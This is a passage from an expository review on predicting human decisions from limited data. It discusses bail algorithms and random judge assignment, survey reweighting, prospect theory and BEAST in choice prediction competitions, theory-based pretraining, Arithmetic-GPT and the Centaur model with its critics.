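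Reweighting fails if the judge never releases some kind of defendant, because no released defendant can then represent that group. It also fails if the judge relied on something missing from the data. For example, if she detained the defendants with convictions who had threatened a witness, and the data doesn't record threats, the released defendants with convictions will make the detained ones look safer than they are. The fifth treatment, which copies outcomes from the most similar released defendants, has the same weakness.

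Steging and Zbiegień trained three kinds of model on the data produced by each way of handling detained defendants, whose outcomes are unknown. For defendants whose outcomes were known, predicted and actual outcomes were only weakly correlated, at about 0.10 to 0.11, whatever the method or model. Yet the method could change the models' predictions considerably, sometimes more than the choice of model did. Accuracy on released defendants therefore gives developers little help in choosing a method. Counting detention as failure also takes the judge's decision as proof of what the defendant would have done, so the model learns to copy judges as well as to predict defendants' behavior.

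### What randomly assigned judges reveal

Courts that assign cases to judges at random provide better evidence. Suppose a second judge receives 1,000 defendants from the same pool and releases 800, of whom 180 fail to appear. If she had released everyone, the failure rate would have been between 18% and 38%. Random assignment makes the two caseloads alike, apart from chance, so this narrower range applies to the first judge's defendants too. If a judge released almost everyone, the range would be very narrow. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used differences between New York City judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct for each race. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to different treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct.

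The second judge's 40 extra failures can be attributed to the 100 extra defendants she released, a failure rate of 40%, only if she would also have released everyone the first judge released. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, point out that statistical tests often reject this assumption, because judges disagree about which defendants are riskier as well as about how many to release. Their method for estimating what would happen if judges released everyone does not require this assumption. Applied to New York City, it suggests that the newly released defendants would have a higher rate of misconduct than those whom judges already release.

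Kolesár and colleagues consider a more modest policy, a quota that makes the strictest 90% of judges release as many defendants as the most lenient 10%. Its effects are harder to assess because the stricter judges might choose people whom no judge currently releases. Without an assumption about how often judges agree, the data can't usefully narrow the range of estimates for how the newly released defendants would behave. The researchers therefore estimated the likely level of disagreement from panels of judges in São Paulo who had ruled on the same cases.

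### Comparing judges with an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues used random assignment in 2018 to test whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than New York City's judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) discuss the study in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. The comparison is simplest when it starts from a lenient judge. An algorithm could detain the 100 defendants it considers riskiest among the 800 released by the second judge above. If 60 of those 100 had failed to appear, 120 failures would remain among the 700 still free, compared with 140 among the 700 released by the first judge. The algorithm would have done better at the same release rate, and the record contains every outcome needed for this comparison. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate outcomes under several assumptions.

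By the paper's estimate, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, measured mainly by failures to appear. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, treating high-risk people leniently when the charge was minor. Stricter judges detained additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants.

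Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions without using outcomes, and it also led to less crime than the judges' own decisions. This is plausibly because the model learned what judges usually do and ignored the distractions of particular cases. Such a model can make better decisions than the people it copies, but it still repeats any mistakes that most of them make.

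These estimates assume that judges mainly want to prevent the outcomes that the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues call other aims omitted payoffs. A judge might care more about violent crime than about missed hearings, or want to avoid racial inequality. She might also release a father because his children depend on him, even though he is fairly likely to miss court. An analyst who sees only his risk score would count her decision as a mistake, but she may have judged the risk correctly and given more weight to the children.

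Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law gives judges few legitimate aims beyond predicting how a defendant will behave before trial. They found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The gains remained after they accounted for the possibility that judges cared about defendants' employment and marriage. These checks make it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing other goals, though they cannot rule out goals that the data don't record.

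Later studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, support a narrower claim. Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing decisions where such mistakes occur improved the results. Whether replacing all decisions also improved them depended on how much a policymaker values freedom relative to safety.

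Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using details missing from its data, such as aggravating circumstances in the case report. Less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a poor guide to a defendant's risk. The study covered only 62 judges, but suggests that unrecorded information improves some people's decisions and worsens others'. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring tool that many American courts use, made more errors than judges and would have imposed cash bail too often. This is compatible with the result of Kleinberg and colleagues, who tested a different and more complex algorithm, but it shows that their result does not apply to risk tools in general.

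### Asking too few of the right people

Even a complete record of answers to the right question can come from an unrepresentative group of people. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven language models from 2024 or earlier with 100 annotators living in the United States. The models and the annotators estimated how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb about social and moral behavior. For every model, the annotators with the closest answers were under 40, unmarried and childless. For eight of the eleven models, the closest income group earned $75,000 to $100,000.

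The study doesn't show where the models learned this pattern, and its small sample makes the comparison between groups uncertain. Each rule had answers from 50 people, so dividing them by income or age can leave only a few people in a group. If one of them answered differently, the group's most common answer could change, which could by itself move the group closer to the models or further from them.

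A skewed sample is easy to correct if every group has enough respondents. Suppose that people over 65 make up 20% of the public, and that 40% of them would give a kidney to the younger of two patients, compared with 65% of everyone else. Across the whole public, 60% would then choose the younger patient. An online survey reaches 900 people aged 65 or under and only 100 older people. If each group answers as its members in the public would, the unweighted result is 62.5%. Reweighting counts each older person's answer twice (20%/10%) and each younger person's 0.89 times (80%/90%), which returns the estimate to 60%.

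If the survey reaches 990 younger people and ten older ones, each older person's answer has a weight of 20, about 25 times the weight of a younger person's. The estimate is still 60% if four of the ten older people pick the younger patient. But in a random group of ten, two or six could easily do so, which would change the estimate to 56% or 64%. The margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, the same as for an evenly drawn sample of about 215 people, although 1,000 answered. Reweighting is still worthwhile for the public as a whole, because the unweighted estimate would be nearly 65%.

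Ten answers are far too few to establish what the older group thinks. The margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so the survey can't show whether most older people favor the younger patient or the older one. A model trained on the weighted answers would treat the quirks of ten people as the judgment of a fifth of the public. Asking each of the ten about 50 pairs of patients would produce 500 recorded choices, but these would still reflect only ten people's values.

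Reweighting also assumes that people who answer a survey resemble those in the same group who don't. Ten people over 65 who complete online surveys may well be healthier than most people their age, and healthier people may think differently about transplants. Reweighting bail cases likewise assumes that released defendants resemble detained ones with the same recorded features.

When a group has given so few answers, analysts often pull its estimate toward everyone else's. If they give the 65% figure for the rest of the public the same weight as ten extra answers, four out of ten becomes (4 + 6.5)/20, or 52.5%. This estimate varies less between samples than the raw 40% does, but it implies that most older people favor the younger patient, when 60% do not. The fewer older people answer, the more the estimate depends on everyone else's answers.

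## Learning risky choice from a few hundred problems

Choices between gambles are the best-measured kind of risky decision. The experimenter states every payoff and usually its probability, so a model has to learn only how people weigh them, not what they believe about a patient or a defendant. No earlier decision hides an outcome, whereas in bail cases detention hides what the defendant would have done if released. About a dozen numbers describe each problem, so researchers can generate thousands of problems, put each to many people, and pay participants according to their choices. Only the participant's own money is at stake, so the gambles leave out much of what makes the kidney decision hard, but they allow a clean test of how far a psychological theory can make up for sparse data.

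### Prospect theory with numbers

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory replaces each payoff x with a subjective value v(x) and each probability p with a decision weight w(p). It then multiplies and adds them, as in an expected utility calculation. A common version of the two functions is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

An α below 1 means that each extra dollar adds less value than the last, as Bernoulli proposed, and a λ above 1 produces loss aversion. A γ below 1 gives relatively more weight to small probabilities and less to large ones, while δ raises or lowers the whole weighting curve.

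Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, fitted these functions to the choices that participants in Israel, mostly undergraduates, made in 182 problems with payoffs in shekels. The best fit was α = 0.91, λ = 1.14, γ = 0.84 and δ = 0.83. A smaller version of the first gamble in the opening section offers a choice between an 85% chance of 100 shekels and a sure 80. The value of 100 is 100^0.91, or 66.1, and that of 80 is 53.9. The 85% chance has a decision weight of 0.78, so the gamble is worth 0.78 × 66.1, or about 51.6, which is less than the sure sum. With the true probability, the gamble would be worth 0.85 × 66.1, or 56.2, which is more than the sure sum. The risk aversion here therefore comes from the weighting of probability rather than the curve for money.

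Plonsky and colleagues predict choice proportions by putting the difference in value through a logistic curve, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The predicted share taking the sure 80 is 1/(1 + e^(−0.25 × 2.3)), or 64%, where 2.3 is the difference in value and 0.25 is a fitted measure of how sensitive choices are to such differences.

The same numbers give the opposite prediction for losses. An 85% chance of losing 100 has a value of −58.8, compared with −61.5 for a sure loss of 80, so about 66% of people should take the gamble. Psychologists call this reversal the reflection effect. The weighting function also overweights any chance below about 24%, so a 1% chance counts as 1.7%.

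The fitted λ of 1.14 implies very mild loss aversion, far weaker than in the earlier coin-bet example. The small stakes may explain this, since loss aversion tends to disappear when amounts are low. For gambles with more than two payoffs, Plonsky and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, a later version of the theory that ranks the payoffs. Each gain's weight is the weight given to the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight given to the chance of winning more.

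### How BEAST simulates a choice

BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) is a psychological model that Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017. It simulates a person who roughly knows each option's expected value but also imagines a few ways the choice might turn out. It has no curves for value or probability.

The simulation starts with the difference in expected value. The gamble above is worth 85 on average, which is 5 more than the sure 80. The simulated person then imagines a few outcomes, using one of four "sampling tools" for each.

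| Sampling tool | What the person imagines | Average lead of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | A payoff drawn with the stated probabilities | +5 |
| Equal weighting | A payoff drawn as if all were equally likely | −30 |
| Sign | Only whether the payoff is a gain or a loss | −15 |
| Contingent pessimism | The worst payoff of each option | −80 |

The sign tool replaces every gain with the full range of payoffs in the problem, which is 100 here. The gamble then averages 85, while the sure sum is worth 100.

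The simulation averages the imagined differences, adds the difference in expected value, and then adds random noise, with less noise when the choice is obvious. The simulated person takes the gamble if the total is above zero. Suppose she imagines three outcomes. In two unbiased draws the gamble pays 100, which is 20 more than the sure 80, and in one pessimistic draw it pays nothing, which is 80 less. The average is −13.3, and adding the expected-value difference of 5 gives −8.3, so she takes the sure 80 unless the noise adds more than 8.3. Repeating this for many simulated people predicts the proportion who will choose the gamble. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) used 1,500 simulated people for each problem.

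People tend to overweight rare events when they read about them but underweight them after seeing how their choices turn out, as Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*. Prospect theory handles this pattern badly, but small samples help BEAST account for it. Three unbiased draws will miss a 1% outcome 97% of the time, so someone who relies on them will usually ignore it. Equal weighting treats all outcomes as equally likely, so it gives the rare one too much weight.

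In BEAST, people compare the two options draw by draw and tend to prefer the one that comes out ahead most often, even if its occasional losses are large. This also differs from prospect theory, in which a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative.

### The choice prediction competitions

Erev, Plonsky and their colleagues organized competitions in 2015 and 2018 to find which models best predict such choices. Participants faced each problem 25 times. They received no feedback on the first five choices, but after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. In some problems the experimenters withheld the probabilities of one option, so beliefs mattered as well as values. The competing models had to predict how often participants chose each option in each of five blocks of five choices.

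In 2015 the teams had 90 problems to learn from. The organizers had designed 30 of these to reproduce 14 known departures from standard theory, such as the reflection effect, and generated the other 60 at random. They tested the programs on 60 new random problems. The baseline they gave the teams, BEAST, had a mean squared error of 0.0098, a typical miss of about ten percentage points. The winner, a slightly modified BEAST with no machine learning, had an error of 0.0088.

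Fourteen of the 25 entries were variants of BEAST, and these took the first 13 places. Noti and colleagues came fourteenth with a machine-learning program whose inputs included quantities from BEAST and prospect theory. Their program's error was close to BEAST's on the 90 training problems (0.0074 against 0.0071) but higher on the new problems (0.0124 against 0.0098), which suggests that it had overfitted more. It still beat every entry based on learning without behavioral theory.

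Standard algorithms did far worse when they received only the numbers describing each problem. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) lists errors from 0.0552 for the best of four algorithms to 0.0739 for a neural network, or typical misses of 23 to 27 percentage points. This was partly because the algorithms lacked arithmetic, not just psychology. They were not given the rule of multiplying payoffs by probabilities, and 90 problems are very few to learn it from.

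The 2018 competition had 210 training problems, including the 150 from 2015, and again had 60 test problems. Teams submitted their code before the organizers released the test problems, so nobody could adjust a model to them. Bourgin and four colleagues won with BEAST-GB, which uses gradient boosting. This method adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. BEAST-GB's inputs were the numbers describing each problem, features based on BEAST's assumptions (such as how often one option beats the other), and BEAST's own prediction. Its error was 0.0057, compared with 0.0071 for an updated BEAST.

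Machine learning had finally won, but only narrowly. The runner-up, another modified version of BEAST with no machine learning, had an error of 0.0059. When Plonsky and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of 60 problems from the original test set, the runner-up beat the winner in about 40% of them. The winner's predictions also correlated at 0.96 with BEAST's, so the algorithm had mostly made small corrections to an already good theory. The only one of the 20 entries to use no behavioral theory came sixteenth. The organizers estimated that a forecast from the winner was about as good as the average choice of 24 people, and a forecast from the theory-free entry about as good as the average of 15.

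Both competitions scored predictions of what a group would do. A separate track in 2018 asked teams to predict the choices of 30 individuals in five problems each, given their choices in 25 other problems. None of the 12 entries beat simply predicting that each person would do what the average participant did in the same problem. This rule was hard to beat because it drew on at least 90 other people's answers to the same problems. Still, having 625 recorded choices per person did not help the teams predict how that person would differ from everyone else.

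### Pretraining on a theory's choices

BEAST-GB depends on experts to break a theory down into useful features. Bourgin and colleagues tried a more general method, which passes the theory to a neural network in the form of data:

1. Generate a large number of new choice problems and have the psychological model predict the choice proportion for each.
2. Pretrain a neural network on these synthetic answers until it closely imitates the psychological model.
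3. Fine-tune the network on the small set of real human choices.

For the 2015 competition's data, the researchers generated about 100,000 problems that were not in the competition and used BEAST to answer them. For the 2018 data, they generated 85,000 and used the updated version. They fine-tuned in very small steps because large steps can erase what a network learned in pretraining. The finished network needs only the numbers describing a problem, with no theory-based features.

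On the 2015 test problems, the pretrained network had an error of 0.0053. The best earlier result, from a combination of models that received BEAST's features and predictions, was 0.0070. On the 2018 problems, the network's error was 0.0048, 16% below the competition winner's.

The 2015 figures also show roughly what the theory and the data each contributed. A standard neural network trained only on the 90 human problems had an error of 0.0739. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099, which is 93% of the way from 0.0739 to the final 0.0053. Although the 90 problems were nearly useless for learning choice from scratch, fine-tuning on them removed almost half of the error that BEAST left.

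These improvements are less certain than the competition results. Bourgin and colleagues worked after the test answers were public and compared about 20,000 network settings while developing their method. The test sets were also small. When the researchers drew samples of 210 problems from a much larger data set, BEAST's error varied widely between samples. They warn that published test sets gradually become unofficial training data, which is partly why they collected the larger data set.

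### How much data the theory replaces

That data set, choices13k, covers 13,006 problems, each answered by an average of 16 people. Bourgin and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and paid each $0.75 plus a tenth of the winnings from one problem. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on growing shares of the rest, with and without pretraining on choices generated by BEAST.

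| Human problems used for training | Error with pretraining | Error without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 (1%) | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| About 400 (4%) | 0.0138 | 0.020 |
| About 10,400 (100%) | 0.00945 | 0.00947 |

With 100 human problems, the pretrained network was more accurate than the other network was with 400, so the theory made up for at least 300 problems. With 400 problems, the pretrained network slightly outperformed a random forest, another standard algorithm, trained on all 10,400. The advantage of pretraining shrank to 0.0009 with 2,600 problems and 0.0003 with 5,200, and it almost vanished with the full set.

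Pretraining on BEAST doesn't entirely replace data on human choices, because the theory itself draws on such data. Erev and colleagues built BEAST around 14 patterns that psychologists had documented over decades, and set its parameters using the 90 training problems of the 2015 competition. Pretraining transfers this evidence to the network, so the next developer doesn't have to collect it again.

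The saving in data also matters least for gambles, where researchers have measured it best. At 16 people per problem and 20 problems per person, another 300 gambles need only about 240 online participants. Collecting 300 more decisions from transplant surgeons would be much harder, but nobody has a model of surgeons' decisions as well tested as BEAST. Even for gambles, BEAST needs numerical inputs. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried to get around this by having language models extract BEAST's features from lotteries described in words.

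### Lifting the theory's constraints

A large data set can also show which of a theory's assumptions make its predictions less accurate. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) looked for such assumptions using 9,831 problems from choices13k. They started with neural networks that had to obey a classic theory, then removed its constraints one at a time. They reported each model's squared error and how often it agreed with the majority of participants.

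The most constrained of these networks had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any utility function. It learned a utility curve much like those economists had proposed and matched the majority choice in 81.4% of problems. A network that could also learn any probability-weighting function, as in prospect theory, reached 82.3%. It overweighted small and medium probabilities, though much less than most earlier studies had found.

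Next, Peterson and colleagues let a network combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, as long as it valued each gamble separately. This reduced the squared error by more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory had. The largest improvement came when they let the network consider both gambles together. This network agreed with the majority in 84.8% of problems. The value people place on a gamble therefore seems to depend on the other gamble on offer. BEAST allows for this, but prospect theory does not.

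The differences in agreement look small partly because the measure ignores the size of each majority. With about 16 people per problem, the measure's noise ceiling is also below 100%.

With as few problems as earlier experiments had used, BEAST predicted better than the unconstrained network, which overfitted, but the network predicted better when there were thousands of problems. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets may have kept psychological theories simple, because researchers couldn't have detected the benefit of more complex ones.

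A simpler model, the "mixture of theories," matched the unconstrained network's squared error with less data. It has two utility functions and two probability-weighting functions, and a small network sets the blend for each pair of gambles. After training, one utility function treated gains and losses alike, while the other weighted losses more heavily than gains. One weighting function left probabilities almost unchanged, and the other overweighted small ones.

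This result suggests that loss aversion is more a response to certain problems than a fixed trait. The best predictors of which utility function applied were the largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs varied. A single λ fitted to all problems, such as the 1.14 above, may therefore average over problems where people are loss averse and problems where they aren't.

The mixture also includes a rule for dominated gambles, whose best payoff is lower than the alternative's worst. Nobody who prefers more money to less should choose one, but some participants do, and the model learns how often. A model meant to predict choices should reproduce these mistakes, but a system that chooses for someone presumably should not.

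The mixture also predicted individuals' choices somewhat better than prospect theory did. After Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned it on some of each participant's choices, its squared error on that person's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

### When the theory is wrong

Later work by the organizers and winners of the 2018 competition suggests that BEAST's trouble with large data sets had more to do with its settings than with its ideas. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of this work, reports that BEAST-GB predicts more accurately than dozens of psychological models and than neural networks trained on extensive data.

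An earlier draft gives the details. With its original settings, BEAST had a completeness of 65.8% on choices13k, measured against a baseline of random guessing. Fitting the settings to choices13k raised this to 88.3%, about the same as the unconstrained network of Peterson and colleagues. Theory still helped gradient boosting when it had about 8,800 training problems. Its error was 0.00915 without any input from BEAST, and adding only BEAST's prediction lowered this to 0.00877, a reliable gain but only about 4%.

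Plonsky and colleagues then turned to a dataset on which BEAST fails badly, with 1,565 problems from 15 experiments. Each problem had at most two payoffs per option and no feedback, and in many of them one option had a far higher expected value than the other. BEAST gives expected value a large fixed weight, but participants in many of these experiments gave it little attention. BEAST's completeness was only 36%, compared with 93.8% for the best of 53 other psychological models, a version of cumulative prospect theory.

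BEAST-GB reached 94.8% on the same problems, even though its inputs included BEAST's poor predictions. It could correct them because BEAST still put the problems in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between its predictions and people's choices. Suppose that 55%, 65% and 75% of people pick the first option in three problems and a theory predicts 70%, 90% and 99%. The theory is typically off by 22 percentage points, but an algorithm that sees enough examples can learn to turn a prediction of 90% into 65%. No such adjustment would work if the theory had put the problems in the wrong order. Removing BEAST's prediction made BEAST-GB only slightly worse, because it learned mostly from the human choices and the other features.

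A poor theory can still limit the final model when data are scarcer. Plonsky and colleagues trained models on 182 problems and tested them on 48 similar ones from the 2018 test set, using choices people made before any feedback. They scored each theory alone and then as an input to a random forest. The priority heuristic, a simple rule that compares worst payoffs first, had an error of 0.238 alone and 0.0375 as an input. Cumulative prospect theory went from 0.0198 to 0.0190, and BEAST from 0.0100 to 0.0092. The random forest removed most of the priority heuristic's error, but the resulting model still had about four times the error of the one built on BEAST.

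Bourgin and colleagues pretrained their networks only on choices predicted by BEAST and leave open whether a weaker theory, such as expected utility, would help as much. They fine-tuned with small adjustments, which risks preserving the theory's mistakes wherever the human data do not correct them. For example, a network fine-tuned on the competition problems would probably still weight expected value as heavily as BEAST does when the gambles' expected values are far apart. The competition's test problems would not reveal this, because few of them include such gambles. Models trained on one experiment can also predict another poorly for reasons unrelated to the theory behind them.

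## Using language models to make up for missing decisions

A developer who wants to match transplant surgeons' judgment has no theory like BEAST to pretrain a model on. But people have written a great deal about hard decisions, in medical journals, court opinions, novels and online arguments. A language model pretrained on that text may already have picked up some of what it would otherwise have to learn from recorded choices.

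### Choosing, predicting and fitting

A developer can ask a language model to make a choice itself, ask it to predict what people will choose, or fine-tune it on choices that people have already made. A model might pick the younger of the two kidney patients every time, but predict that 75% of the public would do so. If the developer has a few hundred recorded choices, she can fine-tune the model on them, as researchers have done with kidney decisions, and its prediction may move toward the true 60%.

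How well a language model does in one of these uses is weak evidence of how well it will do in the others. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, written descriptions of gambles from choices13k and told it to choose. Its answers explained 14.2% of the variance in human choice proportions, compared with 31.6% for the difference in expected value alone. The researchers then recorded the model's internal representation of each problem, the list of numbers it computes just before it produces a word. A regression on those numbers, fitted to human choices, explained 66.2% of the variance, or 54.0% on problems left out of the fitting. The model evidently held information about the gambles that was useful for predicting people's choices, even though its own choices were not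 like theirs.

Pretraining on text can also mislead a model, because the considerations people write about most don't always decide a particular person's choice. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Personalized Decision Modeling* that language models reasoning about travel tend to rely on cost and time, and overlook factors such as loyalty to a rail pass or a dislike of changing trains. Their system, ATHENA, uses recorded choices to correct for this. A language model proposes formulas for the utility of each option, and the system keeps the one that best fits the choices of a demographic group. The language model then describes each person's preferences and constraints, and revises the description to fit what that person chose.

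ATHENA predicted Swiss travel choices and vaccine decisions better than the alternatives, raising the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, by at least 6.5%. Removing either the formulas or the personal descriptions lowered performance by at least 18%. The text and the recorded choices therefore seem to supply different information, and a developer without recorded choices from the people concerned would miss much of the benefit.

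### What a model can learn from arithmetic alone

Meta hasn't published Llama 3's training data, so outsiders can't tell which part of it helps the model predict people's decisions. To control all of the training data, Zhu and colleagues built Arithmetic-GPT, a language model with about 10 million adjustable numbers, compared with Llama 3's 70 billion. They trained it on a million random equations, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2. The first gives the expected value of a gamble, and the second gives the present value of two delayed payments, each worth 20% less for every period of waiting. The training data contained no sentences and no human choices.

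The researchers then froze the model, gave it the expected-value calculation for each gamble, and fitted a regression from its internal representations to human choice proportions. The regression learns from human choices, so only the representations come from arithmetic. The table shows the variance explained in choices13k and in the 2018 competition's data. "Fitted" problems were used for fitting, and "new" problems were held back.

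| Model | choices13k, fitted | choices13k, new | 2018 competition, fitted | 2018 competition, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | not reported | 54.2% | not reported |
| Arithmetic-GPT | 70.8% | 57.7% | 65.5% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3's representations | 66.2% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 35.0% |
| Neural network trained on human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% | 97.8% | 50.3% |

The columns for new problems are the more reliable ones. The network trained on human choices explained 97.8% of the variance in the competition's 270 problems when it had been trained on the answers, but only about half the variance when it had not. Prospect theory has only a few adjustable numbers, so its score would probably fall much less on new problems. If so, Arithmetic-GPT beats prospect theory by about six points on choices13k but has no clear advantage on the competition data, where its score has a standard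 error of about five points.

It did better on intertemporal choice, in which people choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. On new problems from two experiments, it explained 57.1% and 83.7% of the variance, about as much as a network trained on the human choices (58.7% and 84.9%). The standard psychological formula for discounting delayed payments explained only 53.4% and 36.1%, even though it was tested on the same problems used to fit it.

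Zhu and colleagues also varied the training equations to see what mattered. The version above used numbers about as often as they appear in ordinary life, with many small sums and many probabilities near 0 or 1. Drawing the numbers evenly instead reduced the variance explained on new choices13k problems only from 57.7% to 56.4%. Giving the answers random plus or minus signs reduced it to 38.5%, not far above the 33.1% for a network with no training at all. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning correct arithmetic. Ten thousand equations worked as well as a million if the network was large enough.

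Training on realistic numbers had a clearer effect on the shape of the representations. Middling probabilities were close together and those near 0 and 1 were spread out, much as in prospect theory's weighting curve. Losses also changed the representation more steeply than gains, with a fitted λ of 1.4. Zhu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people depart from expected value because they make errors in calculating it. But the networks trained on evenly drawn numbers had fewer of these distortions and predicted people almost as well, so the distortions can't explain much of the predictive success.

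Arithmetic-GPT supplies the arithmetic that standard algorithms lacked in the choice prediction competitions. A large language model may predict choices between gambles well for the same reason, regardless of what it has learned about human psychology. If so, success with gambles is weak evidence that pretraining on text will help with the kidney patients, where the difficulty is not arithmetic. The Arithmetic-GPT experiment also doesn't measure how much pretraining on arithmetic reduces the number of human choices needed, because the regression for new problems used 90% of each data set.

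### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a set of 160 psychological experiments that they rewrote as text. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, in experiments that range from risk-taking to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained an added set 0.15% as large.

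They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Before each response, Centaur received the experiment's instructions and everything the participant had done so far, and assigned a probability to each possible next response. Centaur typically gave the participant's actual response a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychological models designed for particular tasks, one of which was a version of prospect theory. (These figures are geometric means, calculated from the published average log-likelihoods.) Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

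Sparse data make it more important to test whether Centaur can predict people's responses in experiments missing from Psych-101. One such experiment replaced the spaceships in a familiar learning game with magic carpets. Centaur gave people's actual responses a typical probability of 60%, compared with 53% for Llama and 54% for a specialized model. In a game with three options to explore, where the most similar training experiments had two, the figures were 66%, 54% and 38%. For logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101, Centaur's figure was only 19%, still higher than Llama's 15%. Centaur also predicted people's responses well in six further kinds of experiment, including one on moral decisions.

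Much of the criticism concerns the claim that Centaur captures how people think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 but disputes the model's contribution to theory, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that accurate prediction doesn't show that a model works as a mind does. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A developer who only wants forecasts can accept these criticisms and still use Centaur. It matters more to her that Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, call Centaur a significant step toward predicting behavior but not yet a reliable simulator of participants.

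Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on information about the task. They altered the text it received for the four tasks on which it had done best. Centaur still predicted people's responses better than the specialized models did on all four tasks when they removed the instructions, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, which Centaur did not follow. On two of the tasks, it beat the specialized models even when the text contained only the participant's earlier responses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

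The order to answer "J" is the least convincing of these tests. Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, not to obey instructions, and the participants in the record did not always press J. When the instructions were removed, the text still described each trial and its result, and a human reader could often guess the task from those descriptions. Centaur did predict significantly better with the original text, so it was using the instructions to some extent. The test with earlier responses alone is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a model can score well on these tasks without any information about the options.

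Binz and colleagues' original paper contains some evidence against the view that Centaur only continues patterns in a participant's responses. In three tasks, the model played from the start and saw only its own earlier responses. In one, a game of choosing between two options with unknown rewards, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. But three laboratory games are a narrow basis for trusting it elsewhere. When a surgeon makes a single decision about one patient, Centaur has no earlier responses to continue, so a developer would need to test it on single decisions before relying on it for them.

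### Training a model to give reasons

Centaur predicts people's choices without explaining them. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried to get both predictions and explanations from Qwen 2.5, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's output by its result instead of giving it correct text to imitate. For each gamble in choices13k, the model wrote twelve answers, each with a chain of reasoning and a predicted choice proportion. The reward for an answer was mainly one minus the gap between the predicted and actual proportions. If 71% of people picked option B, a prediction of 60% earned 0.89 and one of 40% earned 0.69. The training then made reasoning that led to above-average rewards more likely.

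On 1,462 held-out problems, the trained model had a mean squared error of 0.0148, compared with 0.0144 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0155 for Centaur's method of fine-tuning. The differences among the three were not statistically significant. The researchers cite an error of 0.0113 for Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories, which receives each problem as numbers. Adding a language model therefore did not improve accuracy for gambles, although a language model can read problems that nobody has converted into numbers.

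The model's reasoning was mostly about expected value and risk aversion, which each made up about 29% to 36% of its steps. To check whether the reasoning depended on the data, Zhu, Xie and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary person who always maximizes expected value. The model soon wrote mainly about calculating and comparing expected values, though it still occasionally mentioned risk aversion, perhaps because it was prompted to predict people's choices.

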